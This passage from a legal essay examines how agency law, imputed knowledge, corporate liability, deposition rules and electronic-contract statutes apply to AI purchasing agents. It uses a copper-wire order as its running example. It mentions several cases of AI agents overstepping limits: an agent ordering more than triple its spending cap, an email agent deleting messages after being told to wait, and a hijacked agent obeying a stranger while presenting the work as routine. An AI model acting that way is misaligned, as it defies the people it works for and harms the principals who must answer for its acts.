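Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Suppose the wholesaler had retired the purchasing agent on 1 March but left its key active and told nobody. An order on 3 March might still bind the company, because apparent authority ends only when the supplier can no longer reasonably believe the agent has actual authority. Having the agent order through an account that hid the company's name wouldn't help the wholesaler much either. Under the Restatement, an undisclosed principal can't rely on private instructions to reduce an agent's authority below what an outsider would have expected if the principal had been known. A human clerk who hid his employer would also become a party to the contract, so the supplier could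 sue him too. A similar claim against an AI agent would be worthless because the agent has no money of its own.

### A cap the supplier knew about, and wire the wholesaler kept

If the wholesaler had told the supplier in January that its agent could not spend more than $50,000 on an order, the $180,000 order would not bind the wholesaler, because the supplier could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority to place it. A signed mandate like the one in the AP2 payment standard would have the same effect if the supplier received it. Desai and Riedl think software could improve on agency law, because a seller's system can require proof of who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends before it accepts an order. Sellers dealing with human agents rely much more on the agent's honesty or fear of liability.

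An unauthorised order can become binding later, through ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The law then treats the act as if the agent had been authorised all along. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for juries in the western United States, the principal must have made "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act, with full knowledge of the relevant events. What the wholesaler knew and did after 3 March therefore matters to ratification, but the clerk's memory still does not.

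Suppose the wire arrives on 20 March, and warehouse staff who have seen only a delivery note sell a third of it. On 15 April the purchasing manager reads the supplier's demand and the session log, learns the price and that the order exceeded the cap, and lets the sales continue. It is much easier to describe these later sales as a conscious decision to approve the order than the March ones. The manager can't keep the wire and offer $50,000 for it, because a principal must ratify the whole bargain or none of it. If he sends back what is left, the wholesaler probably hasn't ratified the order, though it may well owe a fair price for the wire it sold.

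The April instance couldn't settle the matter by replying "order confirmed" to the supplier. An agent who lacked authority to make a contract ordinarily lacks authority to approve it afterwards, and the instance also knew about the order only from the supplier's letter.

Ratification also requires that whoever acted was the ratifying party's agent or claimed to be. In the case that the American Law Institute reports, the plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified an unauthorised text-message advertisement sent by another company, AC Referral. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The copper order meets this requirement if it named the wholesaler as the buyer.

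### Damage that an agent does on the job

An agent can also do harm that involves no contract, such as deleting a stranger's files or publishing something false about a competitor. Lawyers call wrongs of this kind torts, and an employer is liable for those an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope covers assigned work and anything else the employee does under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer's.

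If the clerk carelessly deletes the supplier's stock records while correcting the copper order on its website, the wholesaler has to pay for the damage. The wholesaler probably doesn't have to pay if he logs in on a Sunday to steal customer lists for his brother. Both answers depend on what he was doing at the time and why. His later amnesia might make his purpose harder to prove, but it wouldn't make the theft part of his job.

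This test is hard to apply to software because it depends partly on what the employee intended. To judge intent, a court could look at the task in the agent's context and the text the model produced before it acted. Summer Yue's email agent was clearly doing its assigned work when it deleted her messages, even though she had told it to wait. A hijacked agent is a harder case because it may be following a stranger's instructions while describing the work as routine.

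### Knowledge that was "present to his mind"

An agent's memory does matter when a rule depends on what the principal knew. A buyer who knows about a defect may lose the right to complain about it, and a seller who knows a statement is false may be committing fraud. When an agent knows the fact and the principal doesn't, courts often impute the agent's knowledge to the principal, meaning they treat the principal as knowing it too. In DeMott's example, a dealer sells a collector's painting as a Vermeer although he knows it is a nineteenth-century forgery. The collector believes it is genuine, but the buyer can sue her for fraud because the law imputes the dealer's knowledge to her.

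Forgetting bears directly on imputation, because an agent may have learned something long before the transaction in which it matters. The leading American case is *The Distilled Spirits*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1870. Someone had used false bonds to remove a large quantity of spirits from bonded warehouses in Boston, where goods could sit untaxed, on the pretense of exporting them through Eastport, Maine. The spirits went on sale around Boston instead, with the tax unpaid. In April 1867 a tax collector seized 278 barrels. Two men claimed them, Harrington 124 and Boyden the rest. Harrington argued that he had bought his in the open market without knowing about the fraud, and that Boyden had acted as his agent for any that came from the fraudulent lot. The trial judge told the jury that if Boyden had bought the spirits for Harrington and knew about the fraud, his knowledge bound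 Harrington. Harrington lost 50 of his barrels.

His lawyers objected that an agent's knowledge should count only if he gained it in the very transaction he was handling for the principal. Lord Hardwicke had taken that view in eighteenth-century England. Lord Eldon later doubted it, since it could require a court to hold that a lawyer who learned something in the morning had forgotten it by the evening. Justice Bradley, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, sided with the later English cases. He held that it doesn't matter when the agent learned the fact, provided it was "present to his mind" when he made the purchase. Whether a court should presume he still remembered it depends on how much time had passed and on other circumstances. Bradley made an exception for secrets, such as facts a lawyer learns from a former client and may not pass on.

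The principal doesn't get the same allowance for a poor memory. Bradley wrote that a principal who is told a fact directly "is bound to recollect" it. He imputed an agent's knowledge to the principal because the law presumes that agents fulfill their duty to report what they know about the business in hand, but an agent can't report what he no longer remembers.

The Restatements kept most of this. The second, published in 1958, rejected Hardwicke's distinction because an agent's mind "cannot be divided into compartments". English courts had been more willing to divide it, and in 1884 one refused to impute to a company something its secretary had learned at a family gathering on the day of a relative's funeral. DeMott, who led the drafting of the third Restatement, explains that its draft imputes facts that the agent knows or "has reason to know", which includes what a reasonable person would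 infer from what the agent already knows. Her example is an estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building, knows that this suggests termites, and decides not to look further.

Forgotten facts remain an exception. According to DeMott, a principal is not deemed to know something the agent once knew but had forgotten by the time he acted. In *Constant v. University of Rochester* (1889), a lawyer had worked for two clients, months apart, on mortgages over the same property. A New York court required clear proof that he had the earlier mortgage in mind when he acted for the second client. It thought he probably didn't, even though the document was still in his office, because he handled an enormous amount of similar business.

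DeMott thinks such decisions put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Agents tend to say they forgot facts that would hurt their principals, and an outsider can rarely show what an agent remembered. She prefers the approach of courts that presume an agent still remembers what he recently learned.

### One instance reads a warning and another buys the wire

An AI agent can lose a fact between sessions, so the exception for forgotten facts could matter much more for software than it did for lawyers. Suppose that on 24 February an instance of the purchasing agent, while comparing products, reads a test report warning that the insulation on one batch of copper wire cracks when hot. It writes no note, and its session ends. On 3 March a new instance buys that batch. When the wholesaler later demands compensation for the faulty insulation, the supplier replies that the wholesaler knew about the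 defect.

If "present to his mind" means "in the context window", nothing was present on 3 March, and the wholesaler would be better off than an employer whose clerk had an ordinary memory. The wholesaler could also easily stay innocent by starting a fresh session before every purchase.

There are good reasons to resist that result. The lapsed-memory cases mostly concern facts that agents learned before they worked for the principal, or while working for someone else. As DeMott points out, an agent has no duty to remember for a principal he doesn't yet have. The February instance was already working for the wholesaler, which decided whether its agent would keep notes. Bradley also took it as agreed everywhere that a principal is bound by what the agent learns while negotiating the particular purchase. If the product comparison was the first stage of the copper purchase, it would be strange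 for the law to treat them as separate transactions just because the software ran them in separate sessions.

The supplier may not need to prove that anyone remembered the report if it sent it as a formal notice. DeMott distinguishes knowledge from notification, which is a communication meant to affect legal rights. A notification generally takes effect when it reaches an agent with authority to receive it, whether or not the agent passes it on. An email to the address the wholesaler had given for safety notices would therefore bind the wholesaler on 24 February, even though the session ended that evening.

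Suppose the February instance did write a note, and the March instance saw a file called "insulation test, failed" but never opened it. That resembles the sawdust, and a court could well find that the agent had reason to know about the defect. If the note was among thousands of others and nothing pointed to it, the situation is closer to the mortgage document in the lawyer's office, although software can search its files far faster than a busy lawyer could in 1889.

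Elapsed time is also a poor guide to what an AI agent has available. Eldon's remark about morning and evening works because human memories usually fade slowly. An agent's session can end at noon and leave nothing for the instance that starts at one o'clock, yet an agent may retrieve a two-year-old note word for word. A court would do better to look at the session log. The wholesaler normally controls that log, so it seems right to apply DeMott's presumption here too and treat the agent as having the warning unless the wholesaler produces records that show otherwise.

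A warning read by another customer's instance should not count against the wholesaler, even if both instances ran on the same model. No information passed between them, and if it had, Bradley's exception for confidential information would often apply. The answer is less clear when two of the wholesaler's own instances each read half of a warning. It depends on whether what different employees know can be combined and treated as the company's knowledge.

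A company can't protect itself by deliberately keeping an agent ignorant, such as when the purchasing manager knows that the insulation cracks and starts a fresh instance to sell the wire to a builder as sound. DeMott discusses an owner who knows that her painting is a forgery and lets an innocent dealer sell it as a Vermeer. She is liable because she used him to mislead the buyer, just as she would be if she had given the buyer a catalogue that she knew was wrong. The same reasoning applies equally well to software, since the dealer only has to convey the false information, as a catalogue would.

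### Whether software can be an agent in law

This section has so far treated the purchasing agent like a clerk, but the third Restatement does not. Under comment e to section 1.04, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and is at present an instrument of the person who uses it. If it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument. Kleinberger (2011) likewise writes in an agency textbook that a machine or program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. The definition of agency also requires the agent's consent, and Desai and Riedl argue that software can't give it.

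If the software is an instrument, the order is the wholesaler's own act, much as a letter is the act of the person whose machine printed it. The wholesaler therefore couldn't escape the contract by arguing that something that isn't an agent can't have had authority to bind anyone. Similarly, in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for bad advice about fares that its chatbot had given a passenger.

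Treating the agent as an instrument, like a printer, is in some ways harsher on the wholesaler, because it can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority, as an employer could argue about a clerk. The copper case would probably have the same result, though, because ordinary contract law also considers what the supplier could reasonably understand. A supplier that knew about the cap would have known that the order was a mistake.

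The difference is greater outside contracts. A tool cannot commit a tort, so an employer cannot be vicariously liable for what it does. Someone whose files the agent deleted would have to show that the wholesaler was itself careless or find another ground for holding it or the developer liable. A tool also has no knowledge, so if the Restatement's position is strictly applied, the February warning gave the agent no knowledge that could be imputed to the wholesaler. The supplier would have to rely on notification or on what some human at the company knew.

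### What the electronic-contract statutes add

Legislatures addressed part of this question long before language models existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) as a model statute for American states to adopt. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers transactions without a person reviewing them, but its official comments describe such a program as a tool.

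Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments explain that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent. The stated purpose is to stop anyone from attributing a signature to a machine instead of the person who runs it. In one example, close to the copper case, a computer programmed to order goods when stock information falls within set parameters sends out a purchase order in its owner's name. The order's legal effect then depends on the circumstances "at the time of its creation, execution, or adoption", so again what the agent can recall in April does not matter. The wholesaler could still present evidence of forgery, for instance that a thief had used the key.

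Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did, so the company can't avoid the contract merely because nobody there intended to buy the wire. According to the commissioners' comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Similarly, under Section 15, an incoming message counts as received once it enters the system that the recipient uses for such messages, "even if no individual is aware". That helps the supplier prove that its warning arrived on 24 February. Other law determines whether receiving the warning amounts to knowing about the defect.

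Section 10, on errors, gives the wholesaler little help. Its special rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and gets no chance to correct it, such as a person who types 1,000 instead of 100. That rule doesn't protect the wholesaler, because its own system was at fault. If the two companies had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a call-back, and only the supplier had skipped it, the wholesaler might be able to avoid an order that the procedure would have exposed as garbled. But the copper order arrived exactly as the agent sent it, so the ordinary law of mistake would apply. The wholesaler's best argument would then be that the supplier had reason to know something was wrong.

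The Act's drafters assumed in their comments that an electronic agent can do only what its programming allows, and their example is a computer that orders within its parameters. An order for more than three times the spending cap doesn't fit that assumption well. The drafters noticed this weakness: they expected that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. They also wrote that section 9 does not change existing rules of attribution, so a court that is unsure how to treat an autonomous agent would have to return to the common law.

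The UN Commission on International Trade Law wrote a more recent text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can enact. Unless the parties have agreed on a different procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. For the copper order, the question is again whether the supplier knew about the cap or had reason to suspect one.

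### Should agency law apply to AI agents anyway?

Some writers would drop the Restatement's position and treat advanced programs as legal agents. An essay in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, argued that this would protect both the users of such programs and the people who deal with the programs, because courts could draw on a large body of settled law. The rules on apparent authority and imputed knowledge would then apply directly, so the supplier wouldn't need to argue by analogy.

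Other scholars take less from agency law. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as agents that know more than their principals or have too much discretion. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act so fast and are so hard to interpret. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and would hold the people who use them to objective standards of behaviour. A court could then ask whether the deletion was reasonable without asking what the software meant by it, which would remove tort law's difficulty about an employee's purpose. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) groups Ayres and Balkin with Maarten Herbosch, whose *Liability for AI Agents* considers how to allocate liability to human principals. Arbel and colleagues accept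 that the law needs to connect each AI action to a human, but think it will eventually have to act on AI agents directly as well.

Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents. Much of that law works by threatening a human agent, who may lose his pay, owe damages or, if he hides who he works for, become personally liable for a contract. Such threats don't deter software. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law as a list of harms to prevent through engineering, especially through the interfaces that connect an AI agent to a seller's system. They regard fears of runaway purchases as exaggerated because an AI agent can't buy anything unless the seller's software allows it.

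Their point about threats is convincing, but it concerns the duties an agent owes. The rules that would bind the wholesaler to the copper order don't depend on frightening the agent, because they put the cost on the principal, who can respond by choosing better software or telling suppliers about the cap. Their reliance on interfaces is also more persuasive for limits than for knowledge. A seller's system can reject an order above $50,000, but it can't easily check whether an earlier instance of the buyer's agent read a warning about the goods.

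That is also where adopting agency law wholesale would cause the most trouble, because it would bring in the exception for forgotten facts, which courts developed for people who can't choose what they remember. Since a company can choose what its AI agent remembers, an unmodified exception would give it a reason to have the agent remember very little. A court that extends imputation to software could avoid this by asking what the agent had learned in the course of the principal's business, whether or not the instance that later acted still had that information.

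## How does a company answer for acts that none of its staff remember?

A company's knowledge of its past is limited to what its staff remember and what its files contain. Staff retire, die or take other jobs, but the company's debts and duties continue, so courts had to decide how a company answers for events that nobody there can recall. The wholesaler in the copper case has a mild version of this problem, because no human there knew about the order when the agent signed it.

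Agency rules determine whether a clerk's contract binds his employer. Punishing a company is harder, because most crimes require a guilty state of mind and a company has no mind apart from the people who work for it. Courts therefore have to choose whose state of mind counts as the company's.

### One employee's mind, or only a senior manager's

For most of 1904, the New York Central railroad's published rate for carrying sugar to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Two of its traffic managers agreed by letter to give a customer 5 cents of that back so that it wouldn't switch to shipping by water. A federal statute banned such rebates. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that its directors and shareholders had never authorised a crime, and that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders.

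The US Supreme Court upheld the fine in 1909. Justice Day wrote that companies could be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents" when those agents act within their authority. The railroad had profited from the rebates and could act only through people like these managers. Day added that the ban had been impossible to enforce while only individuals faced punishment.

The managers' purpose when they made the agreement was what counted, so their letters would have proved the same thing if both managers had died before the trial. Some memory was missing in the case, because the clerk who kept the rebate books had left due to illness and nobody produced the books. The trial judge let the jury decide how much weight to give each fact, and Day saw no harm in that.

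English law took a narrower view. In September 1969 a pensioner went into a Tesco supermarket in Northwich for a packet of washing powder that a poster in the window offered at 2s. 11d. The cheap packets had sold out, an assistant had refilled the shelf with ordinary ones, and the cashier charged him 3s. 11d. Prosecutors charged Tesco with giving a misleading price. The statute allowed a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions, so Tesco blamed the store manager. The House of Lords, in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), accepted this. The manager ran one of several hundred stores and was not a director or similar officer, and Tesco had trained and supervised him properly. (He had also written "All special offers O.K." in the store's record book that morning without checking the shelf, so anyone who later relied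 on the book would have been wrong.)

*Tesco* became a leading authority for the rule that a company is guilty of a crime requiring a guilty mind only if the offender represents its "directing mind and will". Few people in a large company are that senior, so the rule made large companies hard to convict. Parliament relaxed it for economic crimes from 26 December 2023. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 now applies the wider test to every offence, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. Under this test, a company commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that job titles don't matter and that "senior manager" is likely to cover anyone with a significant role in deciding how a substantial part of the business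 is run. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) warns that good compliance procedures are no defence.

The manager of a single Tesco store would probably still not be senior enough. An AI agent that did all of a company's purchasing might have a large enough role, but the definition covers only individuals. Handing decisions to software could therefore leave fewer people whose state of mind prosecutors can attribute to the company.

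### Adding up what different employees knew

In a large organisation, one employee may know half of something and another the other half. The best-known decision on whether the company then counts as knowing the whole is Judge Bownes's opinion in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

US banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to the bank's Prudential branch and handed one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The teller gave him the total, always more than $10,000, in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A trial jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, but acquitted McDonough and the two former head tellers who stood trial with it.

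The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank argued that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. Bownes disagreed. He wrote that companies divide knowledge into compartments just as they divide work, and that a company can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

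The bank's objection is serious, because pooling employees' knowledge can produce a guilty mind that nobody had. Suppose a warehouse worker at the wholesaler knows that the insulation on one batch of wire cracks when hot, and a salesman knows that a builder wants wire for a boiler room. Neither knows what the other knows, and the salesman sells the builder that batch. Their combined knowledge implies that the wire is dangerous in the boiler room, but convicting the wholesaler of fraud would punish it for a decision to endanger the builder that nobody made. It seems much fairer to hold that the wholesaler should have warned the builder, since it chose how its warehouse and sales staff communicate.

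The jury instructions in the bank's case partly reflected this difference. Pooling could establish what the bank knew, but the jury also had to find that it had acted wilfully. That required either an employee who wilfully failed to file a report or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law, and there was evidence for both. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". In May 1983 every branch manager and head teller had received written instructions to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. The branch learned on 7 August 1984 that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. It could still have reported the 31 July withdrawal on time, but it filed nothing. Bownes allowed the jury to treat this later inaction as evidence of the bank's earlier attitude.

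The case is a weak test of the objection because there was so much evidence that particular people knew the rule that the bank might well have lost without any pooling. Another federal appeals court later took the objection more seriously in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money. It refused to let a jury establish a company's guilty knowledge by combining pieces of innocent information from different employees.

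An AI purchasing agent could easily divide knowledge in the same way. One instance might read that a batch of wire has a certain coating while another reads that the coating cracks. If instances counted as employees, the wholesaler would be treated as knowing both facts under Bownes's reasoning. The Restatement treats software as a tool, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover instances. The case for extending it is fairly strong where only a duty to warn is at stake, because giving two instances a shared file is much easier than getting two departments to talk to each other. For fraud, a court would still need to find a person who meant to deceive.

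### A witness who speaks for the company

In US federal courts, lawyers can question a witness under oath before trial, in a deposition. Until 1970, a party suing a company had to guess which employee to summon, and each one could say that somebody else knew the answer. The drafters of the federal rules called this practice "bandying". Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure ended the guessing by allowing a party to depose the company itself.

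The party first sends the company a notice that describes the topics "with reasonable particularity". Since a 2020 amendment, the two sides must also discuss the topics in good faith. The company then chooses one or more people to testify on its behalf. They can be directors, employees or anyone else who agrees, and they need not have seen the events. The other side can't insist on a particular witness, even the person who knows most. But the witnesses must testify about information "known or reasonably available to the organization", so the company has to find that information and teach it to them. If a witness can't answer questions on one of the topics, the company has to supply a better-prepared one.

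The answers count as the company's own. Winton (2013), in *Corporate Representative Depositions Revisited*, explains that this mainly helps the other side, which can use the answers against the company at trial. The company can use them in its own favour only where the witness has personal knowledge. It can still contradict its witness later, as a person can correct earlier testimony, but it should expect questions about why its account changed.

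*United States v. Taylor* (1996) shows how far the duty to prepare extends. The US government was suing Union Carbide and others over the cost of cleaning up a site contaminated with pesticides. It wanted to question the company on 76 topics about its relationship with a business called Grower Service from 1959 to 1981. Union Carbide had sold that business in 1981, eight years before the lawsuit, and many of the people involved had left or died. The company offered to produce its current employees, then give the government a list of retired ones who might know more and "leave it up to the government" to question them.

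Magistrate Judge Eliason rejected this plan. He observed that a company can outlive any person and "can discharge its 'memory,' i.e. employees", but it must still prepare a witness with whatever is reasonably available from documents, former employees and other sources. The witnesses also had to study others' earlier testimony in the case. Eliason accepted that this could be burdensome but said the duty comes with being allowed to do business as a company.

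Eliason dealt with old documents in a similar way. The other parties held papers that appeared to come from Union Carbide or its former subsidiaries, and Union Carbide had refused to accept them as genuine before checking its own files. He ordered it to search its archives, and those of its lawyers, before it challenged any such document. The wholesaler is in much the same position when the supplier produces an order signed by the wholesaler's agent. Saying that it has no memory of the order would not be a sufficient answer if it had not yet checked its logs.

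Union Carbide appealed, but District Judge Tilley (1996) affirmed *United States v. Taylor* and held that the age of the events made no difference. Grower Service had found many old documents after its own witnesses testified, and Union Carbide was asking to question those witnesses again. Tilley thought this showed why a party should prepare before the deposition.

### When the information is gone

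Sometimes a company searches properly and finds nothing. Eliason wrote that in that case it "may plead lack of memory", as an individual witness can. According to Winton, the company should then tell the other side that it has investigated and that the information is not reasonably available. If the other side insists, the company can send a witness to describe the search, or put the same facts before a judge and ask to be excused. Cohen Seglias' *Rule 30(b)(6) Depositions* quotes *Dairyland Power Co-op. v. United States* (2007), where the court held that a witness does not break the rule by failing to supply information unavailable to the company.

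The loss may still harm the company at trial. Under Eliason's order, if Union Carbide offered no witness on a topic, it could not use its own documents or its current or former employees as evidence on that topic without "extremely good cause". He could also bar all its other evidence on the topic. Eliason meant to stop Union Carbide from claiming ignorance at the deposition, investigating thoroughly afterwards, and surprising its opponents in court. He allowed for information that a company discovers later in good faith, and Union Carbide could still dispute the conclusions its opponents drew from their own evidence.

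The New York State Bar Association's *Report on Rule 30(b)(6)* (2004) describes a case against the government of Iran in which the judge wrote that if Iran made a proper effort and still found no witness, "then so be it". But if Iran found one later and couldn't explain the delay, the judge might exclude the evidence. These courts accept that an organisation may honestly not know something, but they make it show that it looked, and they try to prevent it from benefiting if it later finds the information at a convenient moment.

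*Rainey v. American Forest and Paper Association* (1998) shows that a poor search for information can hurt a company's case. Rainey sued her former employer, a trade association, for unpaid overtime. At a deposition, the association's witness maintained that her job was exempt from overtime pay but couldn't describe her duties or how she had divided her time. The association later produced a sworn statement with those details from another former employee, who had worked closely with Rainey. The judge refused to consider it because the association could have obtained the same information before the deposition. The association had named the former employee as someone who knew about Rainey's hours, but the judge held that naming her was not enough, and Rainey won without a trial.

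Most companies receive lighter penalties. The New York State Bar Association found that judges often describe the duty in stern terms and then merely order another deposition or make the company pay some costs. In *Bank of New York v. Meridien BIAO Bank Tanzania* (1997), a witness could say nothing about one of his three topics. The judge treated this as a failure to appear but neither excluded the company's other evidence nor awarded costs.

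### Did *Taylor* go too far?

Winton, who defends companies, thinks the courts have given their opponents a one-sided advantage. Much of the criticism comes from Kent Sinclair and Roger Fendrich, whose 1999 article both Winton and the New York State Bar Association rely on. Sinclair and Fendrich object less to the search for old facts than to Eliason's further requirement that the witness give the company's "position", including its opinions and its interpretation of documents and other people's testimony.

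Suppose three outsiders give conflicting accounts of who authorised a shipment in 1965, and nobody at the company knows which is right. Under *Taylor*, if the company wants to support one account at trial, its witness has to explain at the deposition why the company believes it. Sinclair and Fendrich call it "glib" to make a company adopt one outsider's version as its own knowledge. In practice the company's lawyers will have compared the accounts, so the witness can only repeat their analysis, which the law normally lets lawyers keep private. The New York State Bar Association adds that it is unfair to make someone with no direct knowledge memorise all this and answer unexpected questions about it. The Association recommends asking for a company's positions through written questions, which its lawyers can help it answer.

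This criticism is persuasive, but it doesn't undermine the more important part of *Taylor*, the duty to collect information from former employees, which the New York State Bar Association itself says few lawyers would dispute. A company that knew something in 1965, and can still learn it with a few telephone calls, should not be able to treat it as forgotten. But the company's current view of other people's evidence is an argument about the past. The rule is meant to make a company disclose what it knows, and that doesn't require a witness to improvise such arguments.

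Other courts have been more willing to quote *Taylor* than to follow it. As of 2004, the New York State Bar Association could find no other court that had adopted *Taylor*'s ban on evidence from outsiders. *Rainey* came close, but the statement excluded there was from a former employee. In *Severn Peanut Co., Inc. et al v. Industrial Fumigant Co. et al*, a later case in another North Carolina federal court, the defendants' witnesses said they knew of no facts showing that Severn had itself been careless. Severn argued that, under *Taylor*, it should therefore win on that issue without a trial, but the court disagreed.

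A Rule 30(b)(6) witness is in some ways like the April instance that reads about the copper order in a log, since both use records made by others to describe events they did not experience. The law accepts this from a company because its witness doesn't have to remember anything. The company must look for the answers, it chooses someone to give them under oath, and it faces consequences if it looks carelessly.

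For the copper order, that duty would fall on the wholesaler. Its witness would probably have to study the session log, the agent's instructions and notes, and the purchasing records, and talk to whoever set up the spending cap. Some of this material might be on an AI provider's computers. Winton describes a 2002 decision that a company's witness must also know what its subsidiaries know, if the company controls them. By the same reasoning, a transcript the wholesaler can download from its provider should count as reasonably available, but records the provider keeps for itself might not.

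### Mergers, sales and new staff

A company keeps its liabilities when its staff are replaced or its shares are sold. When two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes over the debts of both and can also take on their criminal liability. In *United States v. Alamo Bank of Texas* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to file the same kind of cash reports as in the Bank of New England case, although the failures had occurred at another bank before the two merged.

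A company can also sell a business by selling its equipment, contracts and customer lists. In the United States, the buyer then generally doesn't take on the seller's debts. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them on, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer is the old company under a new name, or if the parties arranged the sale to escape creditors. Some states add an exception for injuries from defective products when the buyer continues the same product line.

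So if the wholesaler sold its copper business in late March, including the purchasing agent and its key, the wholesaler would normally still owe the $180,000 for the March order. The buyer would not take on that debt just because it now ran the agent that had placed the order. But the logs might go to the buyer, just as some documents about Union Carbide's old business were in Grower Service's files. A careful wholesaler would keep copies, or at least a contractual right to see the originals. If the wholesaler's owners instead moved everything into a new company with the same staff and closed the old one, the supplier could argue that the new company was just a continuation of the old one.

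These rules work reasonably well for debts, because a supplier needs to know whom it can collect from. Punishment is harder to justify if the company has changed completely since the crime. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, argues in *Successor Identity* (2019) that US criminal law is too crude, because a successor answers for its predecessors' crimes however much it differs from them. Drawing on philosophical work on personal identity, he would consider whether the features of the old company that led to the crime, such as its policies, practices and culture, survive in the new one. If they do, the new company can properly be punished even after a restructuring. If they have gone, punishing it may hurt people at what is effectively a different company.

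On Diamantis's approach, the case for punishing the Bank of New England would have been weaker if, before the trial, it had dismissed the branch's managers, retrained every teller and installed software that filed the reports automatically. Changing its name and moving its head office would have made no difference. His view resembles Khoury and Matheson's account of Leon the conquistador, who stops being blameworthy when nothing is left of the attitudes behind the massacre. Diamantis's approach also gives companies a reason to fix whatever went wrong.

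If reform always cancelled punishment, a company could plan to profit from a crime and reform just before the trial. A company doesn't feel remorse or suffer as it changes, so reform might cost it less than the fine. Prosecutors also can't easily tell whether a company has changed its culture or only its handbook. These are good reasons to let reform reduce a company's punishment without always cancelling it, and to make the company give up its profits from the crime and compensate its victims whether or not it reforms.

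Under Diamantis's approach, the main concern with the copper order is what caused the overspending. If the wholesaler switched to a new model in late March but still wrote the spending cap as a line of text that compaction could delete, the main cause would remain. If it kept the same model but made the signing service refuse any order above $50,000, it would have removed that cause. The wholesaler's arrangements for limiting spending therefore matter more here than whether the same model is still running.

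### An AI agent without a company behind it

An AI agent resembles a small company in that both can act through short-lived parts and rely on records of what they did. The comparison holds for attribution, because people can link an order to a business without finding a single lasting mind behind it. It is much weaker for everything that comes after attribution, because a company has property, a continuous legal existence and duties to keep records, and an AI agent may have none of these.

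The New York Central could pay its $108,000 fine from the same funds that had paid the rebates. An AI agent may control a bank account, but the money normally belongs to the company that deployed it, so a fine on the agent would be a fine on that company. Excluding the agent's evidence at a trial wouldn't affect the agent either, whereas Union Carbide stood to lose money if it couldn't present its case.

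A company is also listed as one entity in a public register, and the law specifies what happens to its obligations when it merges or closes. A developer can copy an agent, change its instructions or give its key to another program without telling anyone, and no merger statute determines which copy keeps the old obligations. The agent's name may stay the same, but it is of little use to a creditor because anyone can reassign it.

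The law requires many companies to keep accounts and tax records, and it required banks to report transactions like McDonough's. An AI agent ordinarily has only the records that its developer and deployer decide to keep, and if those are lost, there may be no other source. A lawyer could still interview a retired Union Carbide manager about 1965, but nobody can interview an instance once its session has closed and its transcript is gone.

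An agent could gain some of these features by contract, for example if its deployer set aside money for claims and promised to keep its logs for ten years. A company run by software, if the law allowed one, would have more of them from the start. Usually, though, the wholesaler is the party that can pay, preserve the logs and send a witness. If the wholesaler went bankrupt and its purchasing agent kept running on a prepaid account, the agent might keep signing orders, but the supplier would have nobody to question and probably very little to collect.

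## What does a digital signature prove about who acted?

When the supplier demands payment in April, its main evidence is the digital signature on the copper order. The wholesaler's agent can't confirm or deny having placed that order. A valid signature is strong evidence that a particular key was used to sign the order, but much weaker evidence of who or what used the key.

### How signing and checking work

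Digital signatures depend on a key pair, two mathematically related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs with it. Anyone may have the public key and use it to check signatures, but it can't be used to make them.

The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for federal agencies, sets out how to sign a message and check the signature. In most of the methods it approves, the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two orders with the same hash, and changing "$180,000" to "$18,000" produces a completely different one. The signer then computes the signature from the hash and the private key. The supplier hashes the order it received and uses the signer's public key to test whether that hash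 fits the signature.

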